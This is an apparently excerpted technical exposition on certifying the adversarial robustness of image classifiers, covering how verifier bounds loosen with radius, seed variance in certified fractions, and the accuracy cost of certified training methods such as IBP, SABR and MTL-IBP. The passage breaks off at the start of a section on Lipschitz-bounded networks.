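An input fails certification at radius ε if the network gives a different answer somewhere in the ball of that radius around it. Even if the network has no such weakness, certification can still fail because the verifier's bounds are too loose or its search runs out of time.

With unlimited time, a complete verifier would fail to certify an input only if the network gives a different answer somewhere within the perturbation radius. The certified fraction would then equal the fraction of inputs that are truly robust.

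An image's distance from the decision boundary depends partly on the image and partly on the network. Bosman and colleagues compared the radii of the same test images across pairs of networks and found an average rank correlation of 0.39. So some digits are close to a boundary for many networks, but an image close to one network's boundary can be far from another's.

Training can move the decision boundary. In one of the fully connected networks, adversarial training based on a simple one-step attack raised the average proved radius on test images from 0.073 with ordinary training to 0.223. The certified fraction still fell as ε grew, but mostly at much larger radii than after ordinary training.

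### Bounds that loosen as the ball widens

A verifier's lower bound on the margin usually falls faster than the true minimum. In the two-ReLU network from the previous section, the true minimum stays at 0.5 for every radius up to 0.5, but the interval bound drops by 2 for each unit of radius and reaches zero at 0.25.

Suppose a ReLU in the first hidden layer receives the value z₀ at the original input, and the absolute values of its weights add up to s. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, its input ranges from z₀ − εs to z₀ + εs, so the ReLU becomes unstable once εs exceeds |z₀|. With z₀ = 0.5 and s = 10, for example, this happens at ε = 0.05. Every neuron in the layer has such a threshold, so the number of unstable neurons cannot fall as ε grows. Interval bounds in later layers also widen with ε, so a verifier that uses them has to treat more of those neurons as unstable.

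The error at each unstable neuron grows as well. Linear relaxation replaces the ReLU's upper limit with a straight line. Writing h for εs, the line is too high by

(h² − z₀²) / 2h

at the point where the ReLU's input is zero. For z₀ = 0.5, this gap is 0 at h = 0.5, 0.375 at h = 1 and about 0.94 at h = 2. Doubling the range from h = 1 to h = 2 therefore makes the error two and a half times as large. The verifier passes these errors on to the margin, so an input can lose its certificate long before the ball reaches the true boundary.

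Liu and colleagues measured this loss on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. They computed radii with both a complete and an incomplete method. For inputs with a nonzero radius, the incomplete method's radii were 44% to 100% of the exact ones. The incomplete method took less than a second per check, compared with an average of 11 seconds for the complete method.

The loss is probably greater in larger networks. In Liu and colleagues' fully connected ReLU networks, the average radius that the incomplete method could prove fell from about 0.02 with three hidden layers of 30 neurons to 0.010 with five layers of 200. Bosman and colleagues used a complete verifier and found no such decline. Their average on test images was 0.052 for a three-layer network with 50 neurons per layer and 0.067 for a nine-layer network with 200 per layer. The two studies used different networks,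 so the comparison only suggests that the main reason for the decline is looser bounds rather than decision boundaries closer to the inputs.

### Searches that run out of time

With a complete verifier, looser bounds first lengthen the running time, because the search has to split the problem into more cases. An input loses its certificate only when the search reaches its limit.

Bosman and colleagues found that time-outs were concentrated around the radius where an input changes from robust to vulnerable, as we would expect from how verifiers work. At much smaller radii, the smallest margin in the ball is well above zero, so even a loose bound proves robustness. At much larger radii, an attack easily finds a counterexample. Near the transition, the smallest margin is close to zero, so only a nearly exact bound can prove robustness, and any counterexamples occupy a small part of the ball,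 which makes them hard to find.

They allowed an hour for each check and recorded both the largest radius they could prove and the smallest at which they found a counterexample. The table shows how often time-outs or memory errors left radii between the two unresolved. They tested radii 0.002 apart for digits and about 0.004 apart for the other images, so they could not have measured smaller gaps.

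| Network | Training | Test images with unresolved radii in between | Test images with no verdict at any radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | Ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| Digits, convolutional | Ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Ordinary | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | Adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
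| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

For the fully connected digit classifier, the gap is barely wider than the spacing between tested radii, so the certified curve is close to the true one. For the adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the gap is 0.048, or about 12 steps of 1/255, so much of the fall in its certified curve could come from the verifier. The CIFAR-10 gaps exclude images with no verdict, so they understate the uncertainty.

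Time limits matter less when comparing networks that were trained with certified training. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, and the Pareto fronts did not change.

A researcher can partly separate the causes by reporting the numbers of refuted and unknown inputs separately at each radius. Refuted inputs are too close to a boundary, but an unknown verdict could have any of the three causes.

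### When a measured curve rises

Time limits can make the measured certified fraction rise slightly with ε, although the nested-ball argument rules this out for the true fraction. Suppose a verifier has five minutes per check and proves 70 of 100 inputs robust at ε = 0.006. At ε = 0.007, it finds a proof in 280 seconds for one input that timed out at the smaller radius. If no other verdict changes, the measured fraction rises to 71%.

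This can happen because the verifier chooses which ReLUs to split using bounds that change with the radius, so a slightly larger ball may lead to a better sequence of splits. Small differences in running time can also matter when a proof finishes near the time limit.

Reusing results across radii repairs the curve. A proof at 0.007 also counts as a proof at 0.006, even if the verifier found none there, and a counterexample at 0.006 also counts at 0.007. The certified radius of an input is the largest radius at which any run proved it robust. The repaired curve never rises as the radius grows, and it is never lower than the measured one because the repair only adds valid proofs.

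Time-outs can also affect the search for a radius. An ordinary binary search, such as the one Liu and colleagues used, tries a middle radius and moves to a smaller one whenever the program cannot prove robustness. If the program failed because it ran out of time, the search may miss a proof at a larger radius. Bosman and colleagues instead ran two radii at a time and cancelled a run when the result of the other had already settled it. With 200 possible radii, they needed about 12 runs per image on average.

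### Le and Cao's experiment

Le and Cao measured the fall in the certified fraction on their two sets of ten networks, one for MNIST digits and one for images of frost on Mars. They converted the frost images to greyscale and reduced them to 28 by 28 pixels. All the networks are residual networks with four layers, trained with an ordinary classification loss. The random seed varies within each set and determines, among other things, a network's initial weights and the order of its training images.

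They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, using the ℓ∞ norm and a five-minute limit per check. They chose this limit because α,β-CROWN had solved few additional problems after five minutes in the 2025 contest. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the certified fraction across the ten seeds. The last column shows how closely each network's counts of certified images matched between the first and second halves of the test set.

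| Images | ε | Mean certified fraction | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 |
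| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The size of these perturbations is uncertain because Le and Cao normalized the images but do not state whether ε refers to the original or the normalized pixel values. On the original scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.007 is 1.8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Normalization for MNIST commonly divides pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.31. On that scale, the same radius would be 0.55 of a step.

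For the frost images, the perturbations are tiny on either reading. Even on the original scale, a radius of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of the step between adjacent grey levels, so the ball around an image stored in the usual 8-bit format contains no other 8-bit image. Rounding the pixel values would remove any perturbation this small, yet the verifier could not certify about 61% of the answers at this radius.

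Le and Cao don't report how many checks timed out, and they ran no separate attacks to estimate how many images were vulnerable. Results from other digit classifiers suggest that the verifier accounts for much of the fall on MNIST. Bosman and colleagues proved average radii of 0.127 and 0.138 for two conventionally trained convolutional networks, although they allowed an hour per check. At a radius of 0.008, Liu and colleagues certified 98% of correctly classified digits with an incomplete method, while Le and Cao's mean was 22.3%. The networks differ in design and training, so Le and Cao's could actually be more fragile. Running strong attacks on the same 20 networks would help determine how much of the fall is due to the verifier.

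### Why the spread between seeds is so large

At ε = 0.007, the certified fraction of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and Le and Cao report a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. The standard deviation of the networks' test accuracy was only 0.057 points.

The experiment's design partly explains why the networks differed less in accuracy than in certified fraction. Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together, but they did not constrain the certified fractions in a similar way. Some networks may have needed more training than others to reach the threshold, so the length of training could have varied along with the seed.

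The slope of the curve explains much of the rest. Suppose that changing the seed moves the whole curve slightly to the left or right. Where the curve is flat, the move hardly changes the certified fraction. Where it is steep, many inputs have radii close to ε, and a small move carries a large number of them across. The spread is therefore roughly

standard deviation of the certified fraction ≈ steepness of the curve × standard deviation of the shift.

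Between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean curve for MNIST falls by 59.3 points, or about 30 points per 0.001 of radius. At that slope, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to shifts of about 0.001, around 14% of the radius. The true figure is probably a little smaller, because averaging ten shifted curves makes the mean curve less steep than the individual ones. So the seeds changed the networks' typical certified radius only moderately, but Le and Cao measured the networks where the certified fraction is most sensitive to such a change. The spread has to shrink at very small radii, where nearly every input is certified, and at very large ones, where almost none is.

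The frost networks fit this pattern less closely. Their curve is steepest and their spread is greatest at the largest radii tested, but between 0.0008 and 0.0009 the spread nearly doubles, from 6.0 to 11.8 points, while the slope increases much less. With only ten networks, one or two unusual ones could produce such a jump.

Le and Cao split the test images in half to see whether a "lucky" seed stays lucky on new data. It does on MNIST, where the correlations are at least 0.966. The correlation falls as low as 0.311 on the frost images, and they conclude that certified robustness may not generalize well from one test set to another.

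A small test set could also explain much of this result. Two frost networks that would certify equally many images in the long run can still differ by several points on a particular 100, because they fail on different images. The Spearman–Brown formula converts a correlation of 0.311 between halves into a reliability of 0.47 for the full set, so a little under half of the variance at that radius reflects lasting differences between networks. Those differences would have a standard deviation of about 4 points instead of 5.9. The correlation is also very uncertain, since with ten networks a value of 0.311 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8.

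Le and Cao doubt that more test data would reduce the variance much. They are probably right for MNIST, where nearly all of the variance reflects lasting differences, but larger test sets could noticeably reduce it for the frost images.

They also object to choosing the seed with the best certified fraction, because this amounts to tuning a network on its test set. The objection applies to researchers comparing training methods. Someone who needs a single network to deploy can choose it using one set of images and measure its certified fraction on another, and the MNIST correlations suggest that the advantage would carry over to similar images.

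### Are published improvements smaller than the noise?

Le and Cao compare the spread with the largest gain in each of 11 papers on certified robustness published between 2019 and 2026. The gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers reports a confidence interval. All 11 gains are smaller than the largest standard deviations in the experiment, 28.9 points for MNIST and 11.8 for Mars frost. Le and Cao conclude that the published improvements are likely unconvincing.

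The evidence is much stronger for MNIST than for the frost images. A chi-square test gives very strong evidence that the MNIST standard deviation exceeds 9.85 points. For the frost images, the standard deviation is not significantly above 9.85 points (p = 0.17), and the evidence that it exceeds the second-largest gain, 8.5 points, is marginal (p = 0.046). The test also uses the largest of six standard deviations, which makes a significant result more likely. At the other five radii, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 gains are larger than that.

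A more serious problem is that Le and Cao's networks are unlike those in the papers. Le and Cao's networks had no certified training, and the radii were chosen to cover the range where the certified fraction goes from high to low. The papers propose ways to make certification succeed, mostly by changing how networks are built or trained. To know whether their gains exceed the noise, we need the variation between seeds for networks like those in the papers.

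Kaulen and colleagues measured the variation between seeds for networks trained with interval bounds. They trained each selected configuration with three seeds, and the largest standard deviation was 0.5 points. Three seeds give a poor estimate for any one configuration, but this was the maximum across all of them. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so even the smallest of the 11 gains would be nearly three times that.

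The slope of the curve helps explain why these networks vary so much less. The network that Melis and colleagues trained for certification on CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 (about 0.0078) some 14 points below its clean accuracy. On average, it loses less than 2 points per 0.001 of radius, compared with about 30 on the steep part of Le and Cao's MNIST curve. If the CIFAR-10 network's slope near 2/255 is close to its average, shifting its curve by 0.001 in radius would change its certified accuracy by only about 2 points.

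However, Kaulen and colleagues' figure may not apply to all 11 papers. Several use randomized smoothing or networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, and the spread between seeds could be different for those methods.

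## How much accuracy does certified training cost?

Certified training usually produces networks that classify unperturbed images less accurately than other networks with the same architecture. The loss is less than one percentage point on MNIST, even at a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it is roughly 8 points at a radius of 2/255 and more than 30 at 8/255.

### The falling curve and the trade-off

This loss is separate from the fall in certified accuracy as the radius grows. Testing a trained network at a larger radius lowers its certified accuracy but not its clean accuracy, because the network has not changed.

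At a fixed radius, choosing between networks can mean trading clean accuracy for certified accuracy. For example, Kaulen and colleagues used the same method to train two networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. One has a clean accuracy of 81.96% and a certified accuracy of 64.11%, and the other has 80.15% and 64.44%. The second network's certified accuracy is 0.33 percentage points higher, but its clean accuracy is 1.81 points lower.

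Researchers usually train a new network for each radius, so published tables make it easy to confuse the effect of a larger radius with the effect of training for it. Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, but these come from two different networks. The one trained for the larger radius also has a much lower clean accuracy, 53.69% instead of 79.21%.

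### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, on the training images. Robust training replaces the loss at each image with the largest loss in the ball around it:

minimize over θ the average, over training images x with label y, of max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(x′, y).

The usual loss L is cross-entropy. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class, so it is large when the margin is negative and approaches zero as the margin grows.

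Finding the maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training runs an attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps to increase the loss and projects back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss at the point it finds cannot exceed the maximum, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. IBP training uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the margin, then evaluates the loss at that bound. Since the loss rises as the margin falls, this gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

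The two bounds can be far apart. In the small network with margin a − b, the margin at x = 1 is 0.5 throughout the ball of radius 0.4, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.474. Any attack finds this value. Intervals give a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin, which corresponds to a loss of 0.854. A negative margin would mean the input is misclassified, so IBP training changes the weights to correct an error that the network does not make.

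### Losses between an attack and a bound

Most current methods mix the two approximations, and each has a setting that controls the mixture. The table shows their results on the same small network at x = 1 and ε = 0.4.

| Method | Loss | Setting in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | L_adv, the loss at the attacked input | none | 0.474 |
| SABR | interval loss for a smaller box of radius τε | τ = 0.1 | 0.505 |
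| MTL-IBP | (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP | α = 0.1 | 0.512 |
| IBP | κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_IBP | κ = 0.5 | 0.664 |
| IBP | same | κ = 0 | 0.854 |

In IBP training, κ is the weight on the ordinary loss. The original version lowers κ from 1 to 0 early in training while raising the radius from zero to its final value, which keeps training stable. Keeping κ above zero to the end favours clean accuracy. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) trained networks with many values of κ to trace a curve of clean accuracy against robustness.

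SABR (Müller et al., 2023) runs an attack, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the adversarial example, shifting the box's centre if necessary to keep it inside the ball. The parameter τ is the box's radius as a fraction of the ball's. A small τ brings the loss close to that of adversarial training, and τ = 1 gives the full IBP loss. MTL-IBP (2024) averages the adversarial and interval losses, with weight α on the interval loss. CC-IBP, a variant, averages the margins before computing the loss.

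De Palma calls such losses expressive because adjusting one setting can move them continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss. In between, the loss may be above or below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the whole ball after training.

The best settings depend heavily on the radius. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma set α to 0.004 for MTL-IBP and used SABR boxes with 1% of the full radius. At 8/255, α was 0.5 and the boxes had 70% of the full radius. Even a weight of 0.004 on the interval loss can matter, because that loss can be many times larger than the adversarial loss.

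Increasing α, the weight on the bound, does not always increase certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using a loss built like MTL-IBP's. As they lowered α, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Raising α past the value that gives the highest certified accuracy therefore lowers both accuracies, and the trade-off between them occurs only below that value.

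### Why training on a bound restricts the network

IBP training can reduce the loss by increasing the margin or by narrowing the intervals. Narrowing the intervals limits which functions the network can compute, and can rule out functions that are accurate and robust but have wide intervals.

Consider the small network with margin a − b + 0.1, which equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1. At x = −1 both ReLUs are inactive for any radius below 1, so the intervals are exact. At x = 1 and ε = 0.4 they give a lower bound of −0.2, although the margin is 0.6. The same function can also be written as

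0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(−x).

Now the intervals are exact at x = 1, but at x = −1 the lower bound is −0.7 when the true margin is 0.1. Each version has loose intervals at one of the two inputs. A third version, 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)), has exact intervals everywhere, but it needs a second hidden layer. A network of fixed size often lacks the spare capacity for this and has to compute a simpler function, which may classify fewer images correctly.

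Using the same radius for every training image restricts the network further. Some images lie so close to another class that certifying the network at that radius would distort its answers elsewhere. Nurlanov and colleagues instead train on each image at the largest radius that interval bounds can currently certify, up to a maximum. At a clean accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10, their networks had an average certified radius of 18% of the maximum, compared with 9% for IBP training. At a clean accuracy of 38% on Tiny ImageNet, the averages were 14% and 7%. These radii come from interval bounds alone, so the gap might differ with a stronger verifier.

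### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Researchers have often trained better networks with intervals than with tighter bounds, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in common use. CROWN-IBP, for example, bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and the output with the tighter linear relaxation CROWN. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues obtained 98.52% clean accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy with intervals alone (IBP), but only 97.94% and 93.25% with CROWN-IBP.

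One explanation, which Melis and colleagues credit to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize. CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU can cause such a discontinuity. A common rule sets this line to z if the upper end of the ReLU's input interval is farther from zero than the lower end, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the input lies between −1 and u. At u = 1.01, the lower line is −1 at the left end of the interval, but at u = 0.99 it is 0 there. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the bound jump, and the gradient doesn't capture the jump because it describes only smooth changes. The interval rule has no such switch, so its bounds change continuously with the weights.

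Mao and colleagues report that IBP training, unlike training with other relaxations, improves propagation tightness, which is how closely the intervals match the network's true range of outputs. How loose the intervals are on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how loose they are on a network trained with IBP.

The advantage of loose bounds disappears at small radii. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared four methods and found that tighter relaxations did better on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and also for ℓ2 perturbations. Kaulen and colleagues found the same at 2/255, where CROWN-IBP reached 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for plain IBP. Their automatic tuning kept much of the CROWN bound at 2/255 and almost none of it at 8/255.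 A likely reason is that a smaller ball makes fewer ReLUs unstable, leaving fewer places where the bound can jump.

### Comparing methods along the whole trade-off

Most papers on certified training report one network per method and radius. If one method has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, readers cannot tell which is better, because a different setting might have reversed the result. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole Pareto fronts. They used IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP to train CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most work in this field uses.

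They tuned all of a method's settings together, including the learning rate, training schedule, attack strength and training radius. A program fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next combination. Each search tried 100 combinations, and they ran it three times per method and benchmark. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used certified accuracy from fast incomplete verifiers. They then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the networks on each front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

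Many published networks were poorly tuned. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the original SABR paper reported 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, and the new search raised these to 81.96% and 64.11%. The older methods gained even more. For CROWN-IBP, the search raised the best published certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%, and the accompanying clean accuracy from 67.60% to 76.33%. Much of the apparent progress from CROWN-IBP to newer methods therefore came from better tuning.

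At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR gave the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods had networks on the combined front, and the differences were small. Certified accuracy at this radius has barely improved since 2021, when a version of IBP training reached 34.97%. The best ReLU network that Melis and colleagues report in 2026 has 35.84%.

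The fronts also show how much clean accuracy falls for each point of certified accuracy gained. On Tiny ImageNet, moving from a SABR network to an MTL-IBP network lowers clean accuracy by 2.35 points and raises certified accuracy by 3.25 points. Of the two SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one has only 0.33 points more certified accuracy than the other and 1.81 points less clean accuracy. Certified accuracy can vary by up to 0.5 points between training seeds, so the 0.33-point difference could be noise, and the network with the higher clean accuracy is probably the better choice.

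### Tuning on the test set

All these figures are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test images. A search that tries hundreds of networks and keeps the best will favour networks that happen to do well on those images. Kaulen and colleagues also trained each combination only once during the search. When they retrained the selected combinations with three seeds, some networks no longer belonged on the front because they were worse than others on both measures.

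Kaulen and colleagues repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 to estimate the effect, this time setting aside a fifth of the training images for validation and measuring the final networks on the test set. The new fronts were worse everywhere for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

Part of the difference may instead come from a smaller training set. If the networks in the second experiment learned from only the remaining 80% of the training images, they would have been less accurate even if the earlier figures were unbiased. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) identifies the amount of training data as the main factor in robust performance. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points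 of certified accuracy. At that rate, losing a fifth of the images would lower certified accuracy by about 1.6 points. Retraining the selected combinations on the full training set would separate the two effects.

The bias matters less when comparing methods that were all tuned in the same way than when estimating how a network will perform on new images.

### The cost on four benchmarks

The table compares certified training with adversarial training of the same architecture. The certified training figures are from Kaulen and colleagues. The adversarial training figures are from Melis and colleagues for MNIST and from De Palma for the other images.

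| Images and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial | 99.43% | about 0% |
| | SABR | 98.77% | 93.43% |
| | IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 1.2% |
| | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| | IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 0.0% |
| | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
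| | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.18% | 17.4% |
| | SABR | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| | IBP | 34.24% | 20.79% |

Verifying adversarially trained networks is slow, so their certified accuracies are rough estimates from small samples. De Palma tested the first 500 images of each set, and Melis and colleagues tested only ten digits. Adversarial training at a very small radius can produce a partly certifiable network, such as the one with 17.4% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

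Melis and colleagues trained a network only on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, to imitate the outputs of an adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy of 89.89% is the closest available figure for ordinary training on this dataset, so an ordinary network of this kind probably reaches about 90%.

With that baseline, we can divide the loss of clean accuracy into the part that comes from training a network to resist attacks and the part that comes from making that resistance provable. At 8/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12 points, from about 90% to 78%, and certified training lowers it by at least another 22. At 2/255, the two losses are about 2 and 6 points. The division is approximate because clean accuracy also depends on the settings used for adversarial training. Two networks that Melis and colleagues trained adversarially at 8/255 have clean accuracies of 73.55%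 and 78.95%.

Certified training can also reduce accuracy under attack. De Palma's best certified network at 8/255 withstands AutoAttack on 36.80% of images, compared with 41.62% for the adversarially trained network. At 2/255 the figures are 70.71% and 73.26%. On MNIST at 0.3, however, the certified network of Melis and colleagues is more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one, at 94.64% against 93.83%.

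### Why the cost is small on MNIST and large on CIFAR-10

The effect of the radius depends on how large it is compared with the differences between classes. Its absolute size cannot explain the gap, because 0.3 is almost ten times as large as 8/255. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would undo almost any change of up to 0.3. A network can approximate this rounding with a few ReLUs per pixel. The intervals for the nearly black or white pixels then shrink to almost nothing in the first layers, which keeps interval bounds tight in later layers.

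Rounding does not work for CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values carry much of the information. High accuracy is hard to reach at 8/255 even without a proof of robustness, as the 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack shows, and the interval bounds make it harder.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested how the distance between classes affects how much accuracy certified training loses. They placed two classes on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions and trained small networks on 500 points. As they moved the spheres closer together, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and certified training grew to as much as 30 percentage points. With the spheres at a fixed distance, the gap grew steadily with the perturbation radius, as it did on CIFAR-10.

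Their explanation is that both changes make more ReLUs unstable, which loosens the relaxation and makes the training loss overstate the worst case by more. When the classes are close together, the network's scores must change quickly between them, so more ReLUs switch state within a ball of a given size. The sphere experiments used ℓ2 perturbations and an older training method based only on linear relaxation, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to SABR or MTL-IBP. But De Palma's settings for those methods follow the same pattern, with far more weight on the interval bounds at 8/255 than at 2/255.

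Newer methods lose less accuracy at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, De Bartolomeis and colleagues found gaps in clean accuracy of up to 25 points between adversarial training and the best purely relaxation-based method. With SABR, the gap in the table is about 6 points, although the two comparisons use different networks.

### Learning from an adversarially trained network

De Palma uses distillation to pass on some of the higher clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to a certifiable network with the same architecture, the student. The student learns to match the teacher's features, which are the values in its last hidden layer. The training loss combines CC-IBP with a penalty on the distance between the teacher's features at the clean image and the student's features on inputs in the perturbation ball. Like CC-IBP, the penalty mixes an attacked input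 with interval bounds.

The table gives De Palma's means over six training runs. ImageNet64 is a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Images and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, with teacher | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
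| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

Every gain is statistically significant except the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255. The teacher has to be robust. When De Palma used an ordinarily trained teacher at 2/255, the student's clean accuracy barely changed, but its certified accuracy fell to 62.52%, which is lower than CC-IBP achieves without a teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, a more accurate teacher with a different architecture did not help, although De Palma had trained that teacher for less time.

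Melis and colleagues use the teacher differently in AD-CERT. The student is given an attacked image and learns to reproduce the class probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean one. AD-CERT adds this term to the IBP loss in place of the ordinary adversarial loss used in MTL-IBP. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 81.55% and 64.60% for De Palma's best-known network. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19%, compared with 43.78% and 27.88%. In each case, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than half a point higher and its clean accuracy is two to four points lower.

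Melis and colleagues also report a much larger advantage for AD-CERT, 5.40 points in certified accuracy at 2/255, when they trained both methods themselves. They used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's method reached only 59.80%, nearly five points below De Palma's own result. The two most important settings matched De Palma's, so Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher accounts for the remaining difference. The 5.40 points are therefore weak evidence that one form of distillation is better than the other.

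Careful tuning without a teacher does about as well as distillation. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network has a clean accuracy of 81.96% and a certified accuracy of 64.11%, both within half a point of De Palma's distilled network. On Tiny ImageNet, their MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 30.67%, about 2.5 points above AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy. Distillation has a clear advantage in De Palma's comparison, where methods with and without a teacher share the same code. Applying the same full tuning search to distillation would show whether combining the two improves results further.

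### Generated training images

More training images can improve clean and certified accuracy together. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) used up to 10 million images generated by a diffusion model that had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. In each pass through the data, 70% of the images were generated and 30% were real. A later version appeared as *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024).

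For ℓ∞ perturbations, they tested SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net, two designs that limit how quickly the outputs can change and do not use ordinary ReLU layers. At 8/255, a million generated images raised the clean accuracy of an ℓ∞-dist Net from 57.19% to 62.02% and its certified accuracy from 34.00% to 37.53%. Both final figures exceed those of every ReLU network with certified training at 8/255 in the tables above. SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 41.78%, up from a previous best of 40.39%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

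Generated images help more when a network overfits more, meaning that it does better on training images than on new ones by a wider margin. One version of SortNet without dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons during training, gained 5.28 points of certified accuracy from generated images. With dropout, SortNet gained at most 1.65 points. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, the certified accuracy of SortNet without dropout rose from 9.20% to 17.28%.

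Images beyond the first million helped little. Going from 1 million to 10 million changed SortNet's certified accuracy by less than a point and slightly lowered the ℓ∞-dist Net's. Brau and colleagues cite a rate of 5 points per doubling from Prach and Lampert, at which a tenfold increase would add more than 16 points. Generated images may help less than new photographs because the generator was trained on only the same 50,000 training images. The networks may also have been too small, or trained too briefly, to benefit from the extra data.

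Altstidl and colleagues did not test ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. If those networks lose accuracy mainly because the bounds restrict them, rather than because they overfit, generated images would help them less.

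## How do networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant trade accuracy for radius?

The Lipschitz constant of a network limits how fast its scores can change as the input moves. Anyone who knows the constant can compute a certified radius from the margin at an input, using a single run of the network instead of a verifier. A large certified radius requires a large margin, and training a network for large margins usually lowers its clean accuracy.

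### From margin to certified radius

A network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm if moving the input by some distance moves the vector of class scores by at most L times that distance:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂.

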